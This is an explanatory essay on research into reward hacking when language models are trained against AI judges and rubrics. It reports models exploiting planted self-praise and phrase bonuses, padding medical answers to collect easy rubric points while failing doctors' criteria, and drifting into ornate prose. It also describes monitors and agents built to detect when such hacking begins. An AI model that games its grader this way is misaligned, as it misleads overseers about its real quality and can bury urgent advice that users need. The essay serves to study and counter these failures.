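Self-praise can also fool judges that use rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models deceived the grader by writing lengthy evaluations of their own answers. In ordinary training, however, nobody knows the true quality of an answer or which bias raised its score.

Wang and colleagues solved this by adding the bias themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on instruction-following and health questions. One AI judge graded each answer against a rubric, and a second checked for a planted feature, which was self-praise, certain words, a phrase of blessing or a particular format. Answers with the feature got a bonus of 0.5, so the researchers could track the rubric score with and without the bonus.

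In six of the eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The total reward kept rising, while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The exploitation began between step 68, for blessings in health answers, and step 478, for self-praise in instruction-following.

How soon a feature spread depended on whether it already tended to appear in good answers. If it did, training reinforced it along with everything else in those answers. Self-praise was more common in weak answers at first, so it took longer to spread. A short training run with no sign of reward hacking is therefore only weak evidence that a longer run would be free of it.

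The damage could spread to tasks outside the training. After training on health questions, the model scored 4.1 on WritingBench with no planted bias and 3.3 with the self-praise bonus. Small differences on WritingBench are hard to trust because it tends to reward gibberish, but this drop was the largest that any of the planted biases caused.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find when the hacking began. It had the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the score without the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, and searched for the step where the change began. The better version found the start in all six cases, usually to within 16 steps. A single answer, like a single story about the galaxy, can look fluent and harmless, and simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases.

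### When the rubric score rises and the answer gets worse

Reward hacking can happen even when the judge scores every individual criterion correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes it to the way rubrics add up scores, which is also how witty dialogue made up for Ruth's unexplained signature in the kitchen scene.

The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with rubrics that typically had 20 to 30 criteria. If a rubric gives points for easy items, such as a reminder to drink water, a model can use them to make up for missing one that takes medical reasoning, such as a correct decision to send someone to hospital. After training, the model's rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by doctors, which it had not trained on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

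One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that question. One criterion required the answer not to bury the advice to seek care in a wordy reply.

Making the answers 42% shorter barely changed the doctors' score, so length alone wasn't the cause. Grouping the same criteria, and giving a group's points only to answers that met every criterion in it, raised that score from 26.0 to 34.9. The paper's full remedy, ProRubric, rewrites the criteria as two to five larger requirements, each with a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points. This raised the doctors' score to 36.8 and the ordinary rubric score to 35.0. The model still did much worse on the doctors' criteria than it had before any training, partly because the scores for the larger requirements are still added together.

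Only writing improved under both kinds of rubric. The table shows results for two model sizes, averaged over three training runs.

| Test of writing | Before training | Ordinary rubric | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench creative test, 4B model | 27.9 | 35.0 | 37.7 |
| EQ-Bench creative test, 8B model | 36.0 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Four general criteria, 4B model | 38.9 | 54.9 | 63.2 |

When two AI judges from different companies compared texts without a rubric, they also preferred the 4B model trained on the ordinary rubric to the untrained one in nearly every pair with a clear verdict.

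Part of the explanation may be that undeserved reward is harder to get in writing. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine but by only 1.3 in writing, too little to distinguish from zero. A story can't get much credit for conveying grief just by naming it. But adding unrequested material still raised the writing reward by 18.9 points, and the paper doesn't explain why the writing improved anyway.

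The writing results also lack the check that exposed the problem in medicine, because no novelists supplied separate criteria. One of the four general criteria is about separating supported claims from uncertain ones, which has little to do with fiction. Every judge was a language model, and if the models share a taste in prose, they could all approve of a change that an editor would dislike.

### Human stories in the training group

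*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) gave the judge a more detailed rubric and put human stories alongside the model's drafts. It trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,388 stories from 100 published anthologies, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

The rubric awards up to 100 points for six strengths, including character, voice and narrative arc. It deducts up to 151 points for ten kinds of fault, including predictability, over-explanation and badly handled dialogue. The judge can add or subtract up to 8 more for anything the other categories miss. Scores can therefore reach 108 or fall far below zero.

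The researchers found that models trained towards the strengths wrote "systematically purple prose", so they added a penalty for overwrought language to the scoring system. Penalising faults was sensible, but it made very short drafts score too well, because they contained fewer sentences in which the judge could find a fault. The researchers scaled down the rewards for short drafts to correct this reversal of the usual bias towards length.

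For each prompt, the model writes five drafts, and the program adds a published human story to the group. Each text's advantage is the distance between its score and the average score of the five drafts. The human story's advantage is then multiplied by up to 0.4 so that it doesn't dominate. If the drafts average 54, the best draft scores 58 and the human story scores 70, the distances are 4 and 16. With the maximum multiplier of 0.4, the human story's 16 becomes 6.4, which gives it 1.6 times as much influence as the best draft.

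This helps when the model's drafts have become very similar and their scores no longer teach it much. It works only while the judge rates the human story above the drafts. If the drafts scored higher, the human story's advantage would be negative, and training would push the model away from it.

That could happen with a stronger writing model. In Rajendhran and colleagues' pairwise tests, Gemini 3 Flash gave GPT-5.4 an Elo rating of 1,574 and the human authors 1,464. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Gemini would choose GPT-5.4's story over the published one about 65% of the time. The trained 9B model scored 1,419, still below the human authors.

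POLARIS also has some of the better evidence from human readers. In a blinded evaluation, annotators clearly preferred the trained model to the original and found it about as good as Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size. In their comments, they most often praised the trained model's atmosphere, voice and scenes. The training as a whole evidently improved the writing, but a comparison with the original model can't show how much of the improvement came from the human stories and how much from the rubric. The training cost just under $500 per model.

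### Turning an expert's criticism into a rubric

A developer may have access to an expert who can't grade 100,000 drafts. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* tests whether a weaker model can do most of the grading. Qwen3-8B writes the stories, and another copy of it grades them. The expert grades a sample at intervals. When the expert's grades begin to fall, training stops and the expert criticises some fresh stories. A model turns the criticism into a new rubric for the weaker model, and training continues.

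The "expert" was Claude Opus 4.1. Training directly on its grades raised those grades by 39 points out of 100, which the researchers treated as the greatest possible gain. The table shows how much of that gain the cheaper methods achieved.

| How the weak grader was prepared | Share of the 39-point gain | Expert grades needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same instructions as the expert | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
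| Rubrics based on the expert's feedback | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Further training on the expert's feedback | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Further training, with more feedback | 100% | 3 times fewer |

The rubrics raised scores by up to 14 points, compared with about 3 for the original instructions. Nearly all of that gain came from the first revision. The weak grader soon gave the new drafts close to full marks, and later rubrics could hardly separate them. Training the grader on the expert's written criticism worked much better, and it kept working longer than training on the expert's scores alone.

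The only evidence for these gains is an AI judge's grades. A result of 100% means that Opus graded the stories as highly as those from a writer trained directly on its grades, but an editor might judge them differently. Training for too long on Opus's grades also made the stories repetitive, so the researchers had to choose a stopping point by hand.

A human expert could replace Opus, but even the rubric method used about 3,000 expert grades. At 1,000 words a story, the expert would have to read 3 million words.

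### Changing the judge as the writing changes

Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, keeps the original judge but adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent stories and looks for suspicious habits in those with above-average scores. It can propose one new penalty at a time, and only for a habit that appears in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every draft, and each penalty that applies lowers the draft's score by half a point. A penalty lapses when the habit disappears.

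With these penalties, the EQ-Bench score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, compared with 54.8 without them. The original judge scored the improved writer lower, averaging 10.9 near the end against 12.2. No people confirmed the improvement. The method can't prevent a habit from starting, because it needs examples of the habit to create a penalty.

Another option is to retrain the judge. Baldo and colleagues did this once, in their other task, where the model plays a mental health counsellor. They collected about 15,000 pairs in which the worse reply showed one of the known bad habits and added them to the judge's 30,000 original examples. The new judge's accuracy on its test set hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a counsellor against it, quality again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new ones.

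### What human readers can add

*Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on reducing reward hacking by leaving out some grading criteria at random, describes a way to detect the problem with little extra grading. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the model's answers. A growing gap between their grades suggests that the model has adapted to the training judge, though the paper notes that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

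The table compares the evidence that each remedy improved writing.

| Remedy | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge (Jia and colleagues) | Better than scalar training in 28 cases, worse in 18, same in 120 | People |
| ProRubric | 2.7 and 4.2 points above an ordinary rubric on EQ-Bench | AI only |
| Detailed rubric and human stories (POLARIS) | Preferred to the original model | People |
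| Rubrics from expert feedback | Up to 35% of the possible gain | AI only |
| Penalties added during training (Baldo and colleagues) | 5.7 points above training without them on EQ-Bench | AI only |

People also preferred the models trained by Motwani and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, so training against an AI judge can improve a model's writing. But training for too long can make the writing worse. Baldo's writer improved before it declined, and in the expert feedback experiment the expert's grades began to fall within a few hundred steps. The judge's score was still rising in both cases, so it can't show when to stop.

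Human readers could notice if a writer trained against an AI judge repeats itself, provided that the developer never uses their verdicts as rewards. They should see several stories from different prompts, as well as pairs of stories for the same prompt, because a reader comparing only two stories has no reason to object to one set in space. Readers will notice the repetition if nine out of ten stories about weddings, burglaries and lost dogs are set there.

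### Did this kind of training give GPT-5 its style?

One critic attributes GPT-5's ornate prose to OpenAI training the model against AI judges that rewarded ornament. The critic inferred this from the finished model's behaviour. To confirm it, outsiders would need to know what scored GPT-5's stories during training and with what instructions.

The explanation is plausible. The prose of POLARIS's early models became overwrought when an AI judge rewarded its strengths, and Heilig found that GPT-5 and its successors gave high marks to ornate nonsense. A writer trained on such marks would probably produce more ornate prose.

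But Heilig tested the released models, which may not resemble the judges that OpenAI used. The training that shaped GPT-5's prose could also have shaped its taste as a judge, so that taste may not have caused the prose. We also can't tell from a strange style what kind of judge the writer was trained against. The "galactic" stories came from training against a judge fitted to human readers' votes, and the gibberish came from training against one fitted to a company's preference data. Human raters who read quickly might also reward showy sentences.

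A direct test of the critic's explanation would be to train two copies of one base model, the first on an AI judge's preferences and the second on people's, with the same prompts and number of steps. If only the first model's writing became ornate, the explanation would be much stronger.
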